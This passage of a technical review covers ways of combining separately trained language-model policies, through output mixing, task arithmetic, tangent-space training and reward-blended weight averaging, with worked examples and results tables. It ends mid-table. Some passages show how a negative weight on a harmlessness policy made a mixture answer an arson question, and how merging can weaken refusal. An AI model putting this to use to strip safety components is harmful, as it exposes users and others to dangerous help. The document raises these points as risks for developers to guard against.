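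In the experiments, products and minimums usually beat the better of the two models, except on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was mostly higher when the approximation to the whole-response product was closer. The method can also combine models with different vocabularies by working on bytes instead of tokens. However, the experiments combined different prompts or general-purpose models, and did not test policies trained on separate rewards.

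### Multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues did test such policies. Their method, multi-objective decoding, multiplies each policy's log-probabilities by a weight the developer sets, adds the results, and picks the token with the highest total. This applies the product rule one token at a time, which they acknowledge may lower quality.

Researchers trained Llama 2 7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then combined the resulting models at their outputs. With the three objectives weighted equally, the combined reward was 12.8 percent higher than when they averaged the models' parameters. Combining outputs also beat parameter averaging on every pair of objectives, but it did worse than joint training on harmlessness and humour.

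They also mixed three existing models, one each for code, safety and general quality. The table gives percentages, and BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model, or weights on code, safety and general | Code | School mathematics | BBH | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| General model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
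| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.6 |

The equal mixture was worse at code than any of the three models alone, so interference can occur even when the models' parameters are unchanged. With a weight of 0.75 on the code model, the mixture beat that model on all four measures but still scored below the general model on mathematics. The exact rule doesn't cover this experiment, because the code model has 7 billion parameters and the others 13 billion, so they can't share a reference model. The mixing weights have to be found by trial, and Shi and colleagues tried only three combinations.

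The weights can also be negative. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness policy a weight of 5 and a harmlessness policy a weight of −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the mixture enthusiastically answered a question about arson. A developer who lets users set the weights should restrict the allowed range, because a negative weight on a safety component pushes the model toward harm.

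### Steering a merged model

In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine weight merging with changes to the output. They first train policies on blends of the rewards, such as 70 percent helpfulness and 30 percent harmlessness, and merge the weights to match the user's preferences. They then train a value model for each reward to predict the final score from a partial response. At each step, they multiply the merged policy's probability for a token by the exponential of that token's predicted value.

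This kind of value model can avoid the failure described above because it averages over endings that one shared model would write. In the example, it would give *a* a value of 2 on each reward and *b* a value of 2.5, so adding the values across rewards would favour *b*. Xie and colleagues also tried taking the value from the ratio of a trained policy to the reference, which needs no extra training. That ratio still reflects the ending the trained policy would choose, so it has the original flaw.

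The table compares hypervolume, the area covered by the best trade-offs each method reached. Higher is better, but only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Helpful and humorous | Summary quality and faithfulness | Helpful and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 8.39 | 2.03 | 5.84 |
| Averaged weights | 8.54 | 2.05 | 6.05 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 8.22 | 2.02 | 6.22 |
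| Merged policies trained on blends | 9.46 | 2.56 | 6.87 |
| The same, with merged value models | 10.09 | 2.50 | 7.04 |
| The same, with separate value models | 10.95 | 2.58 | 7.18 |

Multi-objective decoding beat weight averaging on only one of the three pairs, and the two methods were close on all three, so the clear advantage that Shi and colleagues reported may depend on the setup. Joint training is at some disadvantage in this comparison because its results cover at most six trade-offs, while the other methods' results cover up to eleven.

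On two of the three pairs, most of the improvement over multi-objective decoding came from the merged policies rather than the value models. Those policies had been trained on both rewards, so their training wasn't fully separate. Xie and colleagues also moved the merged weights further from the starting model than plain averaging does, which may explain part of the gain.

Merging the value models roughly halved text generation time compared with running them separately. Training each value model took about 22 GPU-hours on average.

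*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes other methods, which steer a frozen base model using one token-level reward model per value and weights set by the user. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) points out that if the reward models were trained separately, mismatched scales distort the weights here too.

### One network with several policies

The PRISM policy mixture of Liang et al., from July 2026, has one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy for all of them. The negative policy learns to produce responses that fail on at least one reward, and the mixture subtracts its logits:

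z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … − γz₋, where α₁ + α₂ + … − γ = 1

Here zₖ are the logits of the positive policies and z₋ those of the negative one. In one experiment with three rewards, the positive weights were 0.55, 0.25 and 0.25, and γ was 0.05. The negative policy then has a mild effect. If it gives one token ten times the probability of another, the mixture lowers the first token's odds relative to the second by 11 percent.

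The derivation starts from the exact product rule and then treats the normalising terms as constant across tokens. That is correct for complete responses, but it leaves out the agreement factor that differed between *a* and *b*. Training probably makes up for some of this, because the mixture generates the training responses and each policy therefore learns from the endings the mixture produces. In the example, the mixture would follow *a* with each ending half the time. Both policies would then receive an average score of 2 after *a* and 2.5 after *b*, and would learn to prefer *b*.

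When Liang and colleagues instead let each policy write its own training responses, strict accuracy on tool calling fell from 36.2 to 34.6 percent. It fell to 34.8 percent when they removed the negative policy and to 34.4 percent when they replaced the separate positive policies with a shared one. These differences are small, and Liang and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between training runs.

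The next table compares the mixture to GRPO on a plain sum of the rewards and to GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the table gives the percentage of answers that were both correct and in the required format. The last two rows are reward model scores.

| Test and model | GRPO | GDPO | Policy mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 6.3 | 8.7 | 28.4 |
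| GPQA, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.2 | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5 3B | 27.5 | 26.8 | 28.6 |
| Tool calling, strict accuracy, Qwen2.5 3B | 27.8 | 36.4 | 36.2 |
| Tool calling, format errors ignored, Qwen2.5 3B | 51.3 | 52.1 | 53.5 |
| Helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen2.5 3B | 4.79 | 4.79 | 4.86 |
| Harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen2.5 3B | 6.34 | 6.33 | 6.36 |

The large gain on DeepSeek-R1 came mostly from format. The mixture used the required format in 81 percent of its GPQA answers, compared with 26 percent for GDPO, while its accuracy was 33.0 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for GDPO. On the 3B model, the mixture's lead over GRPO on GPQA is about five questions out of 448.

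Liang and colleagues also report a lead of 8.0 points in the overall science score for Qwen2.5 1.5B, but one of the averages used to calculate it doesn't match its component scores. Recalculating that average reduces the lead to 2.6 points. The method looks at least as good as GDPO in these tests, but the evidence for a large general advantage is weak.

Raising the weight on correctness, format or length after training gave the best result on that measure on average, as intended. Individual responses could still change in unwanted ways. For example, when asked to buy two cinema tickets, the model called the purchase tool if correctness had the largest weight, but looked up show times if format or length did.

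With three rewards, the mixture runs four policies. On a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the time per response from 2.01 to 2.12 seconds and didn't change peak GPU memory. The hardware evidently had spare capacity, and a server at full capacity would probably slow down much more. The mixture also needed about half as many training steps as the other methods to approach its best scores, but each step involves more computation.

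For someone with finished components, this method is better described as joint training with adjustable weights than as a way to combine separately trained policies. Every positive policy updates the same network, the mixture generates the training responses, and the reference policy at each stage is the current mixture. The gradients of different rewards can still conflict in the shared network. Adding a reward later would change that network for all the others, unless the developer froze it and trained only a new prefix. The results don't show that policies from independent training runs would mix equally well.

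### When to mix outputs

Mixing outputs is the safer choice when the components are already trained and the developer has little confidence that their weight changes are compatible. Each component still works as it did in its own tests, so there is no risk of merge collapse. The developer can also set a faulty component's mixing weight to zero immediately, or give safety more weight on medical questions.

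The main argument against combining models at their outputs is the memory and computation needed to run them. Three separate 7-billion-parameter models take up 42 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a merged model takes up 14. If the components are adapters on one base model, they can share most of that memory, but each token still requires three passes through the network. For a service with heavy traffic, the extra computation can exceed what a merge or another training run would require. The developer also needs access to every component's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

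Before relying on a mixture, the developer should check whether choosing token by token makes its responses worse. One way is to sample complete responses from every component and from the mixture, then rank them all by the whole-response product. If the top-ranked responses score clearly better on the combined reward than the mixture's usual responses, the components probably favour the same openings for different reasons. Sequential Monte Carlo may then be worth the extra computation.

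## When weight changes from separate training add up

With merging, the developer adds the components' weight changes together once, then runs a single network instead of running several components for every token. But adding two weight changes doesn't usually add their effects. How close the result comes to the sum of the separate effects depends on the base model, how far training moved each component's weights, and the kind of training.

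### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced task vectors and showed that arithmetic on them often works. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, separately on each of eight image classification tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or handwritten digits. They added the task vectors to the original weights and chose the merge coefficient on held-out data. Adding two task vectors kept 98.9 percent of the specialists' accuracy on average, and adding all eight kept 91.2 percent.

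Subtracting task vectors also worked. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Adding a random vector of the same size affected neither toxicity nor text prediction.

The image tasks were a favourable case because each picture belongs to only one task. But a request for malware involves both a code component and a refusal component.

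Ilharco and colleagues noticed that the task vectors were nearly orthogonal (at right angles) and speculated that this is why they could be added with little interference. Song and Zheng describe near-orthogonality as the assumption behind addition, but warn that weight space is nonlinear, so components can interact in ways a linear approximation doesn't capture.

### Orthogonal changes can still interact

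Let f be any single number that the network computes for a given prompt, such as the logit of one token. Near the base weights θ₀, a change τ gives approximately

f(θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(θ₀) + g · τ + ½ τᵀHτ

Here g is the gradient of f, and H is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. To find the joint effect of two task vectors, we can apply the formula to τ₁ + τ₂ and subtract the effect of each one alone. Almost everything cancels, which leaves

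f(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) − f(θ₀ + τ₁) − f(θ₀ + τ₂) + f(θ₀) ≈ τ₁ᵀHτ₂

The left side is the gap between the merged model and the additive prediction. Zhu and colleagues measured this gap by running four models on one prompt.

Two vectors are orthogonal when τ₁ᵀτ₂ = 0, but their interaction is τ₁ᵀHτ₂, which can still be nonzero. For example, if τ₁ = (1, 0), τ₂ = (0, 1), and H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 off it, the vectors are orthogonal but their interaction is 0.9. To see how much this can matter, let f be the model's loss and let both entries of its gradient be −0.8.

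| Change to the weights | Gradient term | Each change's own curvature | Interaction | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ alone | −0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| τ₂ alone | −0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| τ₁ + τ₂ | −1.6 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| ½(τ₁ + τ₂) | −0.8 | +0.25 | +0.225 | −0.325 |

Each change alone improves the model, but their sum makes it worse than the base model. Halving both changes fixes this, because it halves the gradient term and quarters the other two. This helps explain why merge coefficients below 1 often work best.

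The angle between the vectors doesn't determine the interaction. With the same H, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also orthogonal but have zero interaction. Orthogonality would guarantee zero interaction only if H were a multiple of the identity matrix, with equal curvature in every direction and no coupling between weights. Layered networks don't meet this condition. In the toy network from the first section, which multiplies its input by two factors, the mixed second derivative is 1, which accounts for the whole excess of 1 in the merged output.

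For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries and differs for every prompt and output, so nobody can compute it in full. The formula also leaves out higher-order terms, which matter when the changes are large. It is therefore more useful for understanding when addition fails than for predicting how badly it fails.

### What joint training corrects

Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, interprets task vectors as approximate gradients, which helps explain why task arithmetic works and where it stops working. In the simplest case, each specialist is trained for a single step of gradient descent with step size η. One specialist's weights change by −ηg₁ and the other's by −ηg₂, where g₁ and g₂ are here the gradients of the two tasks' losses at the base model. The two task vectors sum to −η(g₁ + g₂), which equals exactly one step of joint training on both tasks.

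The match ends at the second step. Each specialist computes its next gradient at its own new position, while joint training computes both gradients at a shared position. After two steps, joint training differs from the sum of the task vectors by approximately

η²(H₁g₂ + H₂g₁)

where H₁ and H₂ are the second derivatives of the two losses. Joint training thus adjusts for the way each task's progress changes the other task's gradient, and merging leaves out that adjustment. The omission grows with the step size and the length of training.

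Ilharco and colleagues' experiments fit this account. As the learning rate rose, merged models lost accuracy faster than the specialists did. In a merge of two image tasks, the merged model's accuracy levelled off after the specialists had been fine-tuned for a few hundred steps.

### The usual conditions for adding weight changes

Researchers usually require the components to share a base model, because networks that compute the same function can store it in different places. For example, a network might have two hidden units that pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. The first unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1, so the network's output always equals its input. Swapping the two units doesn't change the output, but averaging the original with the swapped copy makes every weight zero, so the merged network always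 outputs 0. Networks fine-tuned from one base model usually keep corresponding units in the same places. Crisostomi's thesis also presents an algorithm that aligns independently initialised networks before averaging them, but it is for networks trained on the same task.

Another common condition is that the specialists lie in a connected region of low loss, so the loss doesn't rise sharply on the straight line between them. Ilharco and colleagues note earlier findings that networks can meet this condition if they share part of their training. However, the condition applies to averages of the specialists, not to sums of their weight changes. In the table above, the loss is low at both specialists and slightly lower halfway between them, but the plain sum is not on that line and does worse than the base model.

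The condition is also weaker for specialists in different tasks. A code specialist may be no better at mathematics than the base model, so mathematics performance can decline steadily along the line from the mathematics specialist to the code specialist, without a sharp drop.

Small weight changes help because the interaction scales with the length of each task vector. If the changes are small enough for the network to be nearly linear, H has almost no effect and their effects on the output add. The merged model can still behave badly when this happens. Suppose that, on dangerous coding requests, the refusal component raises the logit for refusing by 3 and the code component lowers it by 4. Together they lower it by exactly 1, so the merged model is less likely to refuse than the base model.

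What a developer really wants is for each component to affect only its own inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this weight disentanglement. For two tasks with no inputs in common, it requires the merged model to behave as follows:

- On inputs from the first task, its output equals that of θ₀ + α₁τ₁.
- On inputs from the second task, its output equals that of θ₀ + α₂τ₂.
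- On all other inputs, its output equals that of the base model.

This can hold in a nonlinear network, because a component can change the outputs on its own inputs in any way, as long as it doesn't change the outputs on other inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a merge falls short by counting how often the merged model's prediction differs from the relevant specialist's. In CLIP, the discrepancy was small near the base model and grew when the coefficients exceeded 1.

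The definition excludes inputs that belong to both tasks, which often matter most for safety. If the code specialist and the refusal specialist respond differently to a dangerous coding request, the merged model can't match both.

### Fine-tuning in the tangent space

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried to enforce these conditions during training. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the base model:

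f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · g(x)

"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" describes fine-tuning a first-order approximation of the model around its pretrained weights, known as the model's tangent space. The approximation is fine-tuned separately for each task, and the resulting task vectors are added. Because it is linear in its weights θ, its second derivatives with respect to θ are zero, so the interaction term is zero and the effects of the task vectors on the outputs add exactly. The developer also has to use the linearised network at inference, which takes more compute than the original by a constant factor.

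The table gives results for three sizes of CLIP after merging the same eight image tasks. "Kept" is the merged model's accuracy as a share of the specialists' accuracy.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary merge | Kept | Tangent-space merge | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 48.4% | 71.4% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 64.4% | 85.1% | 88.8% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

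Tangent-space training helped at every model size, but least on the largest model, where ordinary merging already worked fairly well. The models were image classifiers much smaller than current language models, so it is unclear how much the method would help with merging language models.

Linearity only partly explains why merging works. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put ordinary task vectors into the linearised network, the smallest model's merged accuracy fell from 71.4 to 57.1 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore relied on nonlinear effects, which were still useful after merging.

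Linearity is not sufficient either. In a repeat of the experiment with randomly initialised networks instead of pretrained ones, ordinary specialists in the smallest network averaged 48.5 percent accuracy, but the merged model scored 5.5 percent, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3. Linearised training did no better, with specialists at 27.8 percent and a merged model at 3.8. The linearised networks have no interaction term, so the failure must come from task vectors changing the outputs on other tasks' inputs. Pretraining evidently makes it possible to change one skill without disturbing the rest.

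### Averaging policies trained on separate rewards

The same arithmetic applies to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced rewarded soups in 2023. They fine-tuned one policy per reward from the same pretrained model and then interpolated the weights:

θ = μθ₁ + (1 − μ)θ₂

Here μ is the user's weight on the first reward. With two rewards, the developer trains two policies and can then produce any trade-off between the rewards without further training. Ramé and colleagues reported that the policies remained linearly connected in tests ranging from summarisation and image captioning to simulated running, and that interpolation often performed nearly as well as training on a weighted sum of the rewards.

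Interpolation finds the exact optimum if both rewards are quadratic functions of the weights with the same curvature. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with unequal curvature. The two weights are x and y, and the rewards are

R₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

R₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best weights for R₁ are (1, 1), and the best for R₂ are (3, −1). When both rewards count equally, averaging the weights gives (2, 0), but the optimum is (2, −0.6). The optimum is closer to the second policy's value of y because R₂ falls four times as steeply as R₁ when y moves away from its best value, and a plain average ignores this difference. The average reward is −3.5 at (2, 0) and −2.6 at the optimum.

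Their remedy is to train each starting policy on a mixture of the rewards. With mixtures of 60 to 40 and 40 to 60, the best weights are about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). The average of these weights is (2, −0.58), where the reward is 0.0006 below the optimum. The trained policies are closer together, so averaging them loses less reward.

The method, which also supplied the blended policies in the previous section's *Merge and Guide* experiments, works as follows for two rewards:

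1. The developer trains briefly with several mixtures, giving the main reward a share β of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and picks the most promising.
2. One policy trains on βR₁ + (1 − β)R₂, and the other on the reverse.
3. For each user preference, the developer solves for the merging weights that reproduce the preferred mixture of rewards.

When Xie and colleagues skipped the last step and used the user's preference directly as the merging weights, the results were worse than rewarded soups on one pair of rewards and only slightly better on two others. The correct weights can fall outside 0 to 1. At β = 0.7, a user who wants a 90 to 10 mixture needs merging weights of 1.5 and −0.5, so the merge extrapolates beyond both trained policies.

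The next table again compares hypervolume, here for policies built on Llama 2 7B. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Rewards | Rewarded soups | Multi-objective decoding | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

Bone Soups also beat rewarded soups on three pairs of rewards for question answering, though by as little as 0.01 for some combinations of rewards and β. Xie and colleagues scored the outputs with reward models and GPT-4, not human raters.

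Part of the improvement may come from moving the merged model further from the starting model, as in *Merge and Guide*. Here, the merged model moves 10 to 50 percent further.

Bone Soups gives up some of the benefit of separate training, because every reward model has to exist before any policy trains, and adding another reward changes the reward mixture for every policy. It makes sense when one developer controls all the rewards and wants an adjustable trade-off, but it doesn't help someone who already has trained specialist models.

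### A shared starting point is not enough

In *LEMUR* (July 2026), Adikari, Peng and colleagues tested weight interpolation on policies that weren't built on a pretrained model. The policies controlled a simulated running robot. Two programs, called "teachers", compared pairs of movements. One favored fast running, and the other favored slower, more economical running. Adikari and colleagues trained a reward model on each teacher's choices, then trained a policy with each reward model, starting both policies from the same initial weights.

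| Share of the second policy | Return for the first teacher | Return for the second teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

Both teachers' returns were lowest when the two policies were mixed equally, at about a third of what they were when one policy made up 80 percent of the mixture. A successful compromise would have lowered one teacher's return to improve the other's. The teachers mostly agreed, with one weighting the two underlying rewards 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60, so a conflict between their values can't explain the result.

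Adikari and colleagues found far better compromises by training a set of policies on both teachers' rewards. They scored these policies with a measure that gives two thirds of the weight to the less satisfied teacher. The best compromise scored 4,886, while the average returns at a share of 0.8 give about 1,840 by the same formula. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first figure comes from the best runs of several policies, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

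Adikari and colleagues suggest that averaging works only if the policies remain in a shared, linearly connected region, and these two had evidently left that region or never shared one. The result agrees with the failed merges of randomly initialised image classifiers. It is also consistent with the original running experiments on rewarded soups, because those policies started from one that could already run. The test covers a single simulated robot, so it can't establish how much pretraining is enough, but it does show that two components with the same initial weights can still fail to merge.

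### Supervised and reinforcement-trained components

Components trained from the same base model can still differ greatly in how well they merge. Ren, Lu and colleagues, in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (ICLR 2026), compared specialists trained by supervised fine-tuning with specialists trained by GRPO. They trained the specialists from Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking search results, then merged them in pairs. The table gives the average score over the five tasks and the loss relative to the unmerged specialists. TIES and DARE discard or reconcile some of the weight changes before adding them.

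| Merging method | Supervised | Loss | GRPO | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 65.1 | | 72.2 | |
| Averaging | 47.9 | 26% | 60.1 | 17% |
| Task arithmetic | 50.6 | 22% | 66.2 | 8% |
| TIES | 49.9 | 23% | 67.1 | 7% |
| DARE | 50.0 | 23% | 67.1 | 7% |

Ren and colleagues report smaller losses for the supervised specialists, from 18 to 22 percent. They give the unmerged average as 61.5, but their five task scores average 65.1, which is the figure used here. This correction slightly strengthens their conclusion.

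The same pattern appeared with two other reinforcement learning algorithms and with base models of 3 and 24 billion parameters. On instruction following, merging with TIES lowered the scores of supervised specialists by 36 percent at 3 billion parameters, 29 percent at 8 billion and 18 percent at 24 billion. GRPO specialists lost less than 5 percent at 3 billion and nothing at 24 billion.

One reason is that GRPO changed the weights much less than supervised training did. The task vector for mathematics had a length of 6.50 after supervised training and 0.78 after GRPO. For code, the lengths were 7.75 and 0.71. The interaction τ₁ᵀHτ₂ scales with the product of the lengths, so at the same angles and curvature it would be about 90 times smaller for the GRPO pair.

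Much of the reduction comes from training on the model's own outputs. Supervised training on correct answers sampled from the starting model gave a mathematics task vector of length 2.36, between the lengths of the other two. These answers are already fairly likely under the model, so learning them takes smaller weight changes.

Reinforcement learning also tends to slow down as it succeeds. If every response to a prompt is correct, all the advantages are zero and the prompt causes no further change, whereas supervised training keeps pushing the model toward its example answers. For a reward of 0 or 1, the average size of an advantage before normalisation is 2p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.095 at p = 0.95. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which weakens the effect, and the size falls only from 1 to 0.44 over the same range. A policy that settles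 at 60 percent accuracy on a prompt still produces large advantages, so Ren and colleagues' argument that advantages vanish as training stabilises holds only for prompts on which the responses end up with equal scores.

The direction of a weight change matters as well as its size. Ren and colleagues moved each specialist's weights toward the merged model and, separately, the same distance in a random direction. The random moves had little effect on either kind of specialist, but moving toward the merged model clearly damaged the supervised ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that weight changes from reinforcement learning on different tasks hardly overlap. Learning from failures may also help, since specialists trained only on successful responses scored lower and lost more when merged.

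Like Cao and colleagues, Ren and colleagues measure percentage losses against the specialists rather than the base model, so components that learned little have little to lose and could look robust for this reason alone. But the merged GRPO models also had much higher absolute scores, which are what most developers care about.

Small changes create a separate problem, because averaging two specialists halves each one's change. This weakens what each specialist learned even if the two don't interact. The dilution probably explains why averaging was the worst method for GRPO specialists. On logic puzzles, averaging lowered their scores by 56 percent, compared with 29 percent for task arithmetic.

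### What the base model already knows

Even components trained in the same way can differ in how well they work after merging. In *Will it Merge?* (January 2026), Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues investigated why, using adapters that each taught Llama-3.2-3B a single fact. From 1,931 multiple-choice questions, they removed the 1,107 that the model already answered correctly. For each remaining question, they trained an adapter on the relevant Wikipedia article, and 639 of these adapters corrected the answer.

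They then merged each adapter with randomly chosen others, usually 50 at a time, and recorded how often the merged model still gave the corrected answer. For some adapters it nearly always did, and for others it almost never did. If all the adapters were equally robust, chance would produce far fewer of these extreme cases.

The best predictor of whether an adapter survived was how close the base model had been to the right answer. Adapters survived more often when the base model gave the correct answer almost as much probability as the most likely wrong one. The size of the weight change predicted very little, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

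Dilution is a simple possible explanation for why some corrections survive merging and others don't. Suppose an adapter multiplies the odds of the right answer over the leading wrong one by 150, which adds about 5 to the log-odds, and a tenth of this shift, about 0.5, survives merging. If the base model gave the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the wrong one 0.35, reversing their order takes a shift of only about 0.15, so the correction survives. If the probabilities were 0.05 and 0.70, it takes about 2.6, so the adapter corrects the answer on its own but not in the merge. The adapters that survived had also raised the probability of the correct answer more during training, so they needed a smaller shift and produced a larger one.

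Rahamim and colleagues found a similar pattern among 81 adapters for whole tasks, each at least 99 percent accurate alone, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The merged model was more accurate on tasks that the base model already did well. This evidence is weaker because they measured the merged model's accuracy, not how much of each adapter's improvement survived. Even if merging erased the adapters completely, a task with a base accuracy of 80 percent would still score higher than one with a base accuracy of 10 percent. The experiment with single facts largely avoids this problem because the base model got all of those questions wrong.

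Size mattered somewhat more for whole tasks. The adapters that survived worst had an average length of 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the other groups. Very large changes may therefore be a warning sign, even though size is a poor predictor of how well the remaining adapters survive.

Rahamim and colleagues also tested whether an adapter's survival depends on its partners. Adapters that had always survived kept nearly the same accuracy whether they were merged with robust partners or fragile ones. They conclude that survival depends mainly on the adapter itself. That may hold for dozens of unrelated facts, each stored in one matrix of one layer, because no single partner has much influence. Partners may still matter when a developer merges two large components. Zhu and colleagues, for example, found that on code prompts, a code component interacted more with a safety component than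 with a mathematics component.

A developer can use the base model's accuracy to decide how much weight each component gets. Rahamim and colleagues propose

wᵢ ∝ exp((1 − base accuracy on task i) / T)

where a lower T makes the weights more unequal. With four tasks, base accuracies of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and T = 0.5, the weights are 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10. In a test with two hard and two easy tasks, the hard tasks kept more of what their adapters had learned than under equal weights, and the easy ones lost little or nothing. But four tasks are too few to show that the rule works generally. It also takes no account of how important each task is, so a developer could end up with a very low weight on a refusal component simply because the base model already refuses most harmful requests.

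## Screening weight changes before merging

A developer can compute many statistics from the components' weights before building a merge, most of them in minutes and without any data. Some of these statistics can rule out a merge, and a few predict collapse fairly well, but none reliably predicts which of two workable merges will perform better.

### Base model, tokenizer and architecture

The easiest check is whether the components share a base model, a tokenizer and an architecture. If the base models differ, the task vectors measure changes from different starting points. If the tokenizers differ, the same row of the embedding matrix can stand for different pieces of text. If the architectures differ, some matrices have no counterpart to be added to.

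Weight statistics can't replace a check of the models' tokenizers and architecture. *MergeSE* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for merging models that classify code and tests it on a compatible and an incompatible pair. Both models in the compatible pair were built on CodeBERT, and their task vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.077. The incompatible pair combined a CodeBERT model with one built on UniXcoder, and its cosine similarity was higher, at 0.102, so ranking the pairs by this measure would have favored the wrong one. The tool rejects the mixed pair because of its tokenizers and architecture, regardless of cosine similarity.

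Merging the compatible pair with the TIES method gave an average F1 score of 0.774 across two datasets of duplicated code, compared with 0.679 for the better specialist. The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

Passing this check establishes very little, because merges can collapse even when all specialists share a base model. The developer should also look up how each specialist was made, because two specialists may share a more recent ancestor than the base model, and the interference score described below can then miss a collapse.

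### Length, angle, signs and main directions

The length of a task vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It measures how far training moved the model's weights. If two components differ greatly in length, the longer one may overwhelm the other when they are merged. But a long vector can lie mostly in directions that barely affect the output, so length alone doesn't show how much a component's behaviour changed.

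The cosine between two task vectors shows whether training moved the models in similar directions. For two random vectors with 7 billion entries, it typically differs from zero by only about 0.00001, so even a cosine of 0.1 is very unlikely to arise by chance. A cosine near 1 usually means that the models share an ancestor or much of their training, and a strongly negative one means that each task vector undoes part of the other. A cosine near zero is harder to interpret, because orthogonal changes can still interact.

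Sign conflict is the share of weights that the two components push in opposite directions. Unrelated task vectors conflict at about half of their weights by chance. A conflict between changes of 0.001 and −0.001 counts as much as one between changes of 2 and −2. Similar rates of conflict can also go with very different outcomes. The rate was 38 percent in Roy and colleagues' compatible pair and about 42 percent in Lee and colleagues' mathematics and code specialists, whose merge collapsed.

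A more detailed check uses a singular value decomposition of each weight matrix's two changes to compare their main directions. In a rank-1 adapter BA, A determines which inputs the adapter responds to, and B determines what it adds to the output. The cosine between two such adapters, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, equals cos(A₁, A₂) · cos(B₁, B₂). It is zero if the adapters respond to orthogonal input directions, but also if they respond to the same inputs and add output in orthogonal directions. Measuring the overlap of the input directions separately distinguishes these cases. This check still covers one layer at a time and leaves out what later layers do with the result.

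Zhu and colleagues tested whether cosine similarity, sign conflict and overlap of main directions could predict non-additivity, the gap between a merged model's outputs and the sum of its components' separate effects. These weight statistics did not predict non-additivity for new pairs of tasks. Code interacted more with safety than with mathematics even after they rescaled all the task vectors to the same length, so length did not explain the difference.

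Predicting interactions from the tasks themselves worked better. Before training summarisation and translation adapters, Zhu and colleagues predicted that these would interact more with safety or instruction-following adapters than with mathematics ones. All eight comparisons matched the prediction when averaged over six kinds of prompt, but only three did on mathematics prompts alone. The comparisons also share many adapters, and randomly assigned predictions would have done as well one time in twelve.

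When a code adapter was merged with a random weight change of the same length, the two added almost perfectly, with an interaction of at most 0.5 percent. The largest interaction on code prompts, 9.3 percent, came from two adapters trained on the same task with different random seeds. Part of that interaction comes from moving twice as far in one direction, but the result is still a reason not to assume that similar components interact least.

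### How the interference score works

Lee and colleagues set out to predict merge collapse, in which the merged model falls far below its base model. They first rescale the task vectors to the length of the shortest one. For each weight, they then compute three quantities from the K rescaled changes:

- Total power P is the average of the squared changes.
- Signal power S is the square of the average change.
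- Interference I is P − S, which equals the variance of the changes across specialists.

This use of "interference" refers to disagreement between weights, not to a loss of performance. Lee and colleagues split it into cancellation, where specialists push a weight in opposite directions, and dispersion, which is everything else. If Pos is the sum of the positive changes at a weight and Neg is the total size of the negative ones, then

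cancellation = the smaller of (2/K) · min(Pos, Neg)² and I

Dispersion includes one-sided change, where one specialist moves a weight and the others leave it alone. The table works through three pairs of changes.

| Changes | Average | P | S | I | Cancellation | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
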